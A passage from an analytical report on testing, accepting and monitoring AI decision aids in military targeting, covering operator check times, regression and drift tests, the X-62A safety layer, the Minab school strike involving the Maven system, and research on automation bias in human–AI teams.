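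Kahn and colleagues call their work the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend repeating it with sergeants and more senior officers. They cite studies by Lushenko and Sparrow that found military participants cautious about how AI should be used, but people who express caution in a survey may not act cautiously on a night shift. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment had 7 or 10 seconds for a first answer and no other duties, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. A trial with serving targeting staff, their own software and planted errors would give an authority much better evidence.

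### What an operator can check in 20 seconds

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. An authority can test this claim by comparing the time operators have with the time a useful check takes. The times below are assumptions for a program that nominates buildings, and the authority should replace them with measurements from its own trials.

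| Check | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recommendation | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Open the records and compare their dates | 15 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Compare the building with a recent image | 1 minute | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Ask a second, independent source | 5 minutes | 6 minutes 20 seconds |

Hawley puts the time for the Tornado decision at ten seconds or less, so an operator could read the recommendation and do little else. The 20 seconds reported for many Lavender checks would be enough to notice an old record, if the screen showed the date, but not to look at a new image. On the Vincennes, about four minutes passed between the first report of an F-14 and the launch, which would allow the first three checks but not a five-minute wait for a second source.

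The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, operators may have had enough time but applied a standard that let many errors through, a problem that more time would not correct.

Operators can spend more than a few seconds on each name even when the list is very long. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 names. Checking each for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total. Checking each for 6 minutes 20 seconds would take about 3,900 hours, which 16 people could complete in a month of eight-hour days. An army that can carry out the strikes can also staff those checks. The checks would confirm who a person is but not where that person will be when the weapon arrives, so someone would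 still have to check the location shortly before each strike.

Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts have 240 hours a day between them. If they did nothing but check recommendations, they could spend about 29 minutes on each of 500 a day, but less than 3 minutes on each of 5,000. Reducing staff can therefore leave too little time for the checks that make human approval useful.

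A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide cannot consult a second source, however well trained it is. It has to question the system earlier, when it chooses the operating mode and finds out which friendly aircraft are due to return.

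## Accepting with limits, and testing again after changes

When testing ends, and before any crew takes over the system, an authority can refuse it, accept it for every planned use, or accept it only under stated conditions. Britain, for example, accepted the Chinook Mk 2 helicopter with a limit on its weight.

### Setting limits that people can check

Limits are most useful when errors cluster. In the earlier example, 24 of the 26 wrong recommendations that got past the operators came in haze. If the program made 200 of its 1,000 recommendations in haze, banning its use in those conditions would leave only 2 errors that got past the operators. The force would also lose the 170 correct recommendations made in haze, so the authority would need to know whether analysts could search the hazy images without the program.

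A limit also has to be specific enough for people or software to notice when the system reaches it.

| Vague condition | Condition that someone can check | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Take care in poor visibility | No detections when visibility is below 5 kilometres | Software hides the detections |
| Use on familiar terrain | Use only inside a mapped area that the tests covered | Software compares coordinates |
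| Confirm targets where possible | A second, independent source for every target | An officer records the source |
| Review from time to time | Approval ends after 12 months or when the model changes | The acceptance authority |

An expiry date on a provisional approval puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep using the system. Without one, the approval can become permanent because nobody reviews it.

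### The X-62A's learned pilot

Engineers can sometimes build a limit into the machine, as they did with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In 2020, a machine-learning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a DARPA simulation, partly by making head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because they risk a collision. Starting in December 2022, machine-learning programs flew the X-62A.

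The learned pilot decided how to manoeuvre, such as how hard to turn and when to roll. Conventional software translated these decisions into movements of the control surfaces and monitored whether the aircraft stayed within its flight limits. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, the software disconnected the learned pilot and returned control to a human safety pilot in the cockpit, who could also disconnect the learned pilot by hand.

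DARPA reported that the X-62A had made 21 flights by September 2023, and that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over those flights. That month it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

The most useful result for an acceptance authority is probably how quickly engineers could change the learned pilot. They could try a new version without being able to explain it, because it still had to fly within the limits. The flights are much weaker evidence that learned pilots seldom fail, since even 21 flights without an intervention would rule out only intervention rates above 13 per cent per flight.

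A simplified calculation shows why engineers can check this kind of safety layer. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,500 metres and is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. The safety layer takes one second to react, then pulls the nose up with a net acceleration of about 39 metres per second squared, or 4 g. The aircraft follows a circle with this radius:

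r = v² ÷ a = 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

Levelling out takes another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 214 metres of height, so the layer must take over at about 1,500 + 125 + 214 = 1,839 metres. An engineer can repeat the calculation for every speed and angle without knowing why the learned pilot dived.

### Why a target is harder to bound

This calculation works because instruments measure height and climbing is usually a safe response. No instrument can measure whether a building is a barracks, so a safety layer would have to rely on another image classifier, which could be just as opaque, or a database, which could be wrong. The safe response is also less obvious, because holding fire can lead to deaths too.

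Software can still enforce simpler conditions. It could block a strike if the newest image of the site is more than 30 days old, if the site is on a list of protected places, or if a public map shows a school there. Passing these checks would not prove that a building is a lawful target. If a check fails, the software should block the strike until someone has reviewed the target again, because a hurried commander could dismiss a warning.

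### Changes that reopen the decision

An acceptance decision covers a particular system in particular conditions, so the authority should reopen it when either changes substantially. The Maven Smart System, for example, has changed in several ways since 2024. CSIS reports that Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven with 179 data sources that year and has since added many more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over how the military could use it.

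| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Another language model replaces Claude | Stored cases, then trials with crews |
| Data feed | Maven receives a new source of intelligence | Cases in which sources conflict or are out of date |
| Theatre | A detector trained on the Middle East moves to the Philippines | Images and maps of the new region |
| Opponent | The enemy adopts a new decoy or paint pattern | Adversarial tests |
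| Scale of use | Maven grows from over 20,000 users in May 2025 to over 100,000 in September 2026 | Trials with crews at the new workload |

A system can also take on new work while its model stays the same. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used for analysing data. This saves analysts a lot of copying between screens. But analysts who compared separate systems may sometimes have noticed when two disagreed, so testers should check whether the combined display still shows such conflicts.

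### Regression tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change, to see whether anything that worked has broken. Testers need to compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old launcher program is right on 900 of 1,000 stored images and the new one on 920. The new version might have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. To see whether luck could explain the overall improvement, testers can use McNemar's test, which considers only the cases where the versions differ:

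(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4

If the versions were equally good, a result of 4 or more would occur about 5 per cent of the time. But if 30 of the new mistakes and only 5 of the corrections involve snow, the same formula gives (30 − 5)² ÷ 35 ≈ 18, which would occur by chance far less than once in 1,000 tests. The new version is probably worse in snow, but an authority that saw only the totals would think it was an improvement and use it in a winter war.

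Testers need to run each prompt several times when the system is a language model. For any system, they should add a test case to their secret set after every serious error in service.

### Watching for drift

Drift monitoring means watching for signs that a system's inputs or results no longer resemble those in its acceptance test. This can happen even when the software stays the same, because the world can change.

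One measure of changed inputs is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models. For each category, p is its share of the acceptance test and q is its share of recent inputs:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

The population stability index measures how much the mix of images has changed since the test. If the test images were 70 per cent sand, 20 per cent fields and 10 per cent snow, and recent images are 30 per cent sand, 30 per cent fields and 40 per cent snow, the index is about 0.8. Banks commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. Software can calculate the index every day because nobody has to label the new images with correct answers, but the index cannot show whether the program is making more mistakes.

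To find that out, analysts have to check a sample. Suppose one in ten of the program's detections was wrong at acceptance. Each week analysts check 100 random detections and raise an alarm if at least 17 are wrong. If the error rate stayed the same, they would get a false alarm about once a year. If it doubled to 20 per cent, each weekly sample would have about an 81 per cent chance of raising the alarm. To find missed launchers, they would need a separate sample of images in which the program detected nothing.

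Neither check would reveal an outdated record. If an army base becomes a school but its database entry stays the same, the program's input does not change, so someone has to compare the entry with the place itself.

### Going back to an earlier version

An armed force that finds a fault may be able to return to the previous version while engineers work on a repair. To do this, it must have kept that version's model weights, instructions, thresholds and data formats, because an old model may not work with a new data feed. Crews should rehearse the switch, and an officer on duty should have the authority to order it.

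Going back to the old version works when the new one caused the fault. It does not help if the enemy or the terrain has changed, and it may not be possible if the government has since barred the old version's supplier. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models.

### What fits into 30 days

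The Pentagon's target of giving users new commercial models within 30 days of release leaves about 22 working days. An authority testing a language model that advises on targets might divide them like this, using assumed times:

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Bring the model onto the classified network and check its security | 4 |
| Rerun the stored cases and compare them with the old version | 2 |
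| Have experts score 299 new answers | 7 |
| Run trials with ten crews | 5 |
| Analyse the results, set limits and update the training | 3 |
| Decide | 1 |

Scoring 299 answers takes about 224 hours in total if three experts each spend 15 minutes on every answer. A pool of six experts, each scoring for six hours a day, would finish in just over six days. If they found no reckless answers, the authority could rule out a rate of 1 per cent or more. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent in the same time, it would need about 60 experts.

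This timetable leaves no time to repair a fault and test again, wait for snow to test in, or find out what operators remember of their training after a few months. Overlapping some tasks would save a few days, but releasing new models in stages might be better. Staff who draft supply requests could have the new model after 30 days, while targeting staff kept the old one until the longer tests were complete. The target, as written, does not seem to require every user to receive a model for every purpose.

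### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school, which was full of children, and 12 structures in a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, says at least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy.

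Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180.

| Source of the count | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | At least 110 |
| American senators, July | About 175 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 | No figure |

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123. The Iranian figure of 168 comes from Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), where the numbers of boys and girls add up to 120, not 110. The senators' figures are in a July statement from Senator Adam Schiff's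 office, and the highest count is in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The prosecutor's total is probably the best estimate, because the prosecutor listed who died and Airwars independently reached nearly the same number. Airwars also counts at least 95 wounded.

### What the government has confirmed

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. On 19 May he said the full investigation was coming to an end. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July Democratic senators asked the administration to disclose the investigation's findings within a week.

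In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December. Public information about the cause therefore comes from reporters, satellite images and mostly anonymous officials.

### How the school stayed on the target list

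The school building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that it was separated from the compound and converted into a school between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images from 2017 show an outdoor play area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry. By Bloomberg's account, American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although images showed walls, separate entrances and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. The inquiry also reportedly identified compressed timelines and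 heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as causes.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes what else the Los Angeles Times learned about the missing information. In 2019 an analyst used a digital tool to flag the changes, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

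Commanders may also have had a more general warning. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. In the CNN text that Egypt Independent published, two sources said the officers went ahead for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is correct, officers were warned, but nothing in the targeting process blocked a strike until someone had dealt with the warning.

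### Maven, the pace of targeting and the missing staff

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), but its part in choosing the school is still unclear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that analysts select in advance, and was probably on a list that the United States had built over decades. If so, Maven may only have displayed an existing entry and helped staff plan the attack. Klare, however, cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not adequately supervised. Both accounts could be true if the software drew up the day's list from the older one.

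The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Klare counts more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A faster process acts on more of the errors already in the records, even if the AI adds none. If one record in 100 is out of date, 1,000 strikes will rely on about ten outdated records, compared with about one for 100 strikes.

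Checking was still possible at that pace. Comparing the records of 1,000 fixed targets with recent images, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, which 42 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. The United States also chose when to start the war, so analysts could have begun weeks earlier. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, or whether Central Command used an optional procedure for vetting the underlying intelligence.

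The Pentagon had also lost staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that it hired about 166 people under a programme to reduce civilian harm, but eliminated the positions under Hegseth. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) says only that he dramatically scaled back the office responsible. No public evidence shows that any of these people would have reviewed the school's record. The shortage of targeting specialists also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

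### Did the AI fail?

Albergotti's sources blamed people and records. They said analysts had missed visible changes or failed to record them, and that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet, where business listings included the school. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported a similar view from former officials, that AI systems had largely worked as programmed but people may have been unable to keep up.

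Crootof agrees that blaming the technology would be a mistake, but she faults the Pentagon for a deeply flawed process of selecting targets. Her argument also supports a criticism of the acceptance decision, because software can work as programmed and still help a crew strike a school. If the Pentagon approved fast targeting software without testing the records it would use or the speed at which staff would have to work, it never tested the system it used in war.

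Both explanations can be true, since one concerns where the error began and the other why nobody stopped it. The second is more useful to an authority because any large database will contain outdated entries. Bloomberg's reports of overreliance on AI have also strengthened that explanation since March. But the Pentagon has not published Maven's acceptance tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers examined old records and wartime speeds or whether commanders ignored the results.

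Testers could have run this kind of test in peacetime. They could have chosen friendly or neutral sites whose current use they knew, including former barracks that had become schools or clinics, and put the old descriptions in a copy of the database. Crews would then have worked through the list once at 100 targets a day and once at 1,000. If they had caught far fewer of the outdated entries at the higher speed, the authority could have capped the number of targets per crew.

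Instead, the Pentagon increased its commitment to Maven. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a programme of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. CSIS reports that he justified the decision by citing Maven's importance to joint command. The department may have had good reasons to secure Maven's funding, but it did so before it knew the inquiry's findings.

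### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software company Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

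These changes address the reported causes more directly than a new detection model would. However, Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst has to enter the correction there or the old record may reappear in another system. Adding these functions should also require a new round of acceptance testing. Central Command has published no results showing how many outdated records they catch.

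The usefulness of the software's flags will depend partly on how many are false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5 per cent of the 990 with current records. Analysts would receive about 59 flags, of which about 15 per cent would be real errors, so officers might learn to dismiss them. But spending half an hour checking each one would take about 30 hours in total, so Central Command could hold every flagged target until an analyst had checked it.

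*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing Maven altogether would have disrupted nearly every American strike in Iran and forced commanders to return to slower methods in the middle of a war. A narrower rule could have suspended strikes on fixed sites until analysts had compared each site's record with a recent image, while leaving Maven available against missiles and moving launchers.

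## How much error each safeguard removes

Checks on old records, better training and a cap on the pace of targeting could each prevent some wrong strikes. An authority that cannot afford all of them can compare them by estimating how many errors each would leave:

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong and c is the catch rate. Operators also turn down good advice. If r is the share of correct recommendations they reject, then:

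correct recommendations rejected = N × (1 − e) × r

In an illustrative example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Operators catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Change | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Get through | Correct ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| Engineers halve the program's errors | 50 | 15 | 35 | 48 |
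| Catch rate rises to 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Catch rate rises to 50%, but operators reject twice the share of correct advice | 100 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Operators would have to catch 65 per cent of the errors to do as much good as halving them. However, operators may become less watchful as the program improves, a risk that *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also describes for clinicians. In this example, halving the errors would still help even if operators then caught none, because 50 would get through instead of 70. But if operators had started by catching 80 per cent, only 20 errors would have got through, and a fall below 60 per cent would more than cancel the improvement.

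A catch rate means little unless we also know what share of correct advice operators reject. Operators who rejected 30 per cent of all recommendations at random would also catch 30 of the 100 errors, but they would reject 270 correct recommendations too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, therefore counts "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by being unable to tell good advice from bad. Ordering operators to be more sceptical may reduce the first loss, but it gives them no new way to recognise an error.

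The formula leaves out targets that the program never reports, so testers have to count those separately.

### What testing changes

A test reduces error only if someone acts on the result. Suppose testers find that 60 of the program's 100 wrong recommendations come in snow, where it makes 200 of its 1,000 recommendations, and that other safeguards catch 30% of errors. If the authority accepts the program anyway, 70 errors still get through. A repair that halves the errors in snow reduces that to 49. Banning the program's use in snow reduces it to 28 but also loses 140 correct recommendations. If the authority refuses the program, none of its errors get through, but troops are left with whatever errors their existing method makes.

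Likewise, when an analyst looks inside the model and finds that it relies on sand, the discovery lowers e only if engineers retrain it or the authority limits its use. The Army had found Patriot's misclassifications in tests before 2003, but the fault remained when the batteries went to war.

### When the crew and the program share an error

Operators cannot catch an error if they check the program's advice against the faulty record that produced it. Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from outdated records, and operators consult the same database. They catch none of those 40 and half of the other 60, which gives the overall catch rate of 30 per cent. Training that raises the catch rate for the other 60 to 80 per cent would still leave 52 errors. If analysts instead compared the records with recent images and corrected those behind 36 of the 40 errors, only 34 errors would remain,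 even without further training. If every error came from the shared database, the catch rate would be close to zero however well the operators were trained.

Adding a second source also removes less error when the two sources share mistakes. If two sources are each wrong about 10 per cent of buildings and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent. If one copied its entries from the other, both will be wrong about the same 10 per cent, and their agreement will make the wrong entries look more certain.

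Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Moehring in which radiologists made a similar mistake. They often overlooked that the AI was using the same information they were, and so counted it twice. Their performance got worse when the AI was uncertain, and the AI did not measurably improve it overall. By contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and AI models did better than either alone on more than 2,100 written cases, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out.

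A second person may make the same errors as the first. *Check the box!* summarises a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Before relying on operators as a safeguard, testers should have them judge a set of targets without the program and see how many of its errors they repeat. If unaided operators misjudge 10 per cent of all buildings but half of those the program misjudges, they are a much weaker safeguard than their overall score suggests.

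### Explanations against deciding first

One way to keep operators' judgement separate from the program's is to make them decide before they see its advice. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing functions with explanations. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestions at once, with reasons and sometimes a confidence figure. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. These three methods reduced over-reliance more than the simple explanations did.

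Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first also takes time, and it can expose an error only if the operator's own judgement is better than the program's. It does let testers count how often people abandon a correct answer for wrong advice. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) measured over-reliance by counting switches to wrong advice.

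Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people over-relied less when the explanation made the error more obvious. For a targeting program, showing the date of a record beside a recent image of the building would probably be more useful than a heat map, because an operator can see at a glance that the two don't match.

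Some displays reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer. People followed wrong advice less often but also relied less on correct advice. When the AI performed poorly, a version that offered analysis without a recommendation reduced both mistakes.

### Training against explanations

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) compared a tutorial with explanations among 249 participants answering logic questions. The tutorial showed people which of their answers were wrong and why. It improved reliance on the AI among those who overrated their own ability but worsened it among those who underrated themselves, perhaps because they came to feel superior to the AI. Neither the tutorial nor the explanations brought a significant improvement across the whole group. People who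 overrated themselves had mainly been ignoring good advice, so their gain probably came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers rather than catching more of its errors.

Evidence on training people about automation bias is also mixed. *Check the box!* reports that participants in the flight-simulation study did better when researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that countermeasures, including training, prompts to verify and exposure to failures, achieved little. In some experiments, people opened the information that would have revealed the error and still missed it, so an authority cannot assume that an operator who opened a record has checked it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that most recommended countermeasures without assessing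 how well they worked.

### Showing operators the test results

Some military research supports telling operators how reliable a system is. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian experiments on a rifle-mounted device that sends a signal to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but silence could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability, but relied on it appropriately when they were told its true reliability. In a further experiment, people used the device better when the display combined the identification with its reliability than when it showed the two separately.

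Civilian experiments suggest that how well people judge when to rely on an automated aid depends on the kind of information they get about it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while a chart of its past performance did not help. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes an experiment in which people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the aid might err.

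Average accuracy may be of little use to operators because they cannot tell from it which recommendations to doubt. Suppose the program makes 800 recommendations in clear weather, 20 of them wrong, and 200 in haze, 80 of them wrong. Operators have time to check only 200 thoroughly. If they know only that the program is right 90 per cent of the time, they may choose at random and cover about 20 of the 100 errors. If they know the results for each kind of weather, they can check all the hazy cases and cover 80.

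A general assurance that a system has been tested is even weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the share of answers participants changed by roughly 1.7 percentage points. Participants saw that description with both right and wrong advice, so it could not help them tell the two apart.

### What the reviews of human–AI teams found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They repeated the analysis for generative AI in 2026. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means people working with AI did better than the comparison.

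| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI help does better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 2024 results, the combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

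An armed force may still have reason to keep its operators when the program scores higher alone. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the program alone makes 100 mistakes. Operators prevent 30 of those wrong strikes but reject 45 correct recommendations, which brings the total to 115. They are worth keeping if a wrong strike does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation. That is probably true for a planned strike on a building, since the target can often wait for another check, but for an incoming missile, rejecting a correct recommendation may be the worse mistake.

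The two reviews differ on explanations. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers and when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These associations come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways, and the researchers treat them as ideas to test. For this later review, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

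Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that only 10 of the 74 studies told participants in any condition whether the answers were correct. Teams that had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.31). For teams that had both, g was +0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

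If feedback is what makes explanations useful, explanations belong in training as much as on the operational screen, because an instructor can give trainees the right answer immediately.

None of these effect sizes can go into the formula as a catch rate. They combine accuracy with measures such as speed and quality.

### From online tasks to targeting

Many of these experiments used students or online workers, who may rely on AI more than specialists do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 76 per cent for online workers. The two groups did not differ significantly when they also saw written reasoning.

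Experienced people can also be misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Targeting staff might likewise come to trust a program after a first week without noticeable errors.

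Targeting is harder than most of these tasks in other ways. A participant judging a review usually has all the evidence on the screen, while a targeting officer may be relying on an old record and facing an enemy who is trying to mislead. The experiments are therefore useful for finding safeguards to try and side effects to look for, but an authority should measure its own catch rate.

No published military study appears to compare explanations, behavioural testing and operator training in the same task. Bryant's project varied what people knew about reliability and how the device displayed it. Kahn and colleagues varied what cadets were told about how well the adviser had been tested, but gave no explanations and did not assign cadets to different training.

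An armed force could fill this gap with one trial. Half the crews would get explanations, half would take a course on the program's failures, and half would see its tested error rates for the current conditions, with equal numbers of crews in each of the eight possible combinations. Testers need about 93 planted errors on each side of a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30 to 50 per cent. With six errors per crew, that means 32 crews, or about 48 if results within a crew are mildly correlated (a ρ of 0.1). They would need about four times as many crews to test whether explanations add another 20 percentage points for crews who have taken the course. Testers could measure the benefit of repairs separately by running the old and new versions of the program on the same independent test set.
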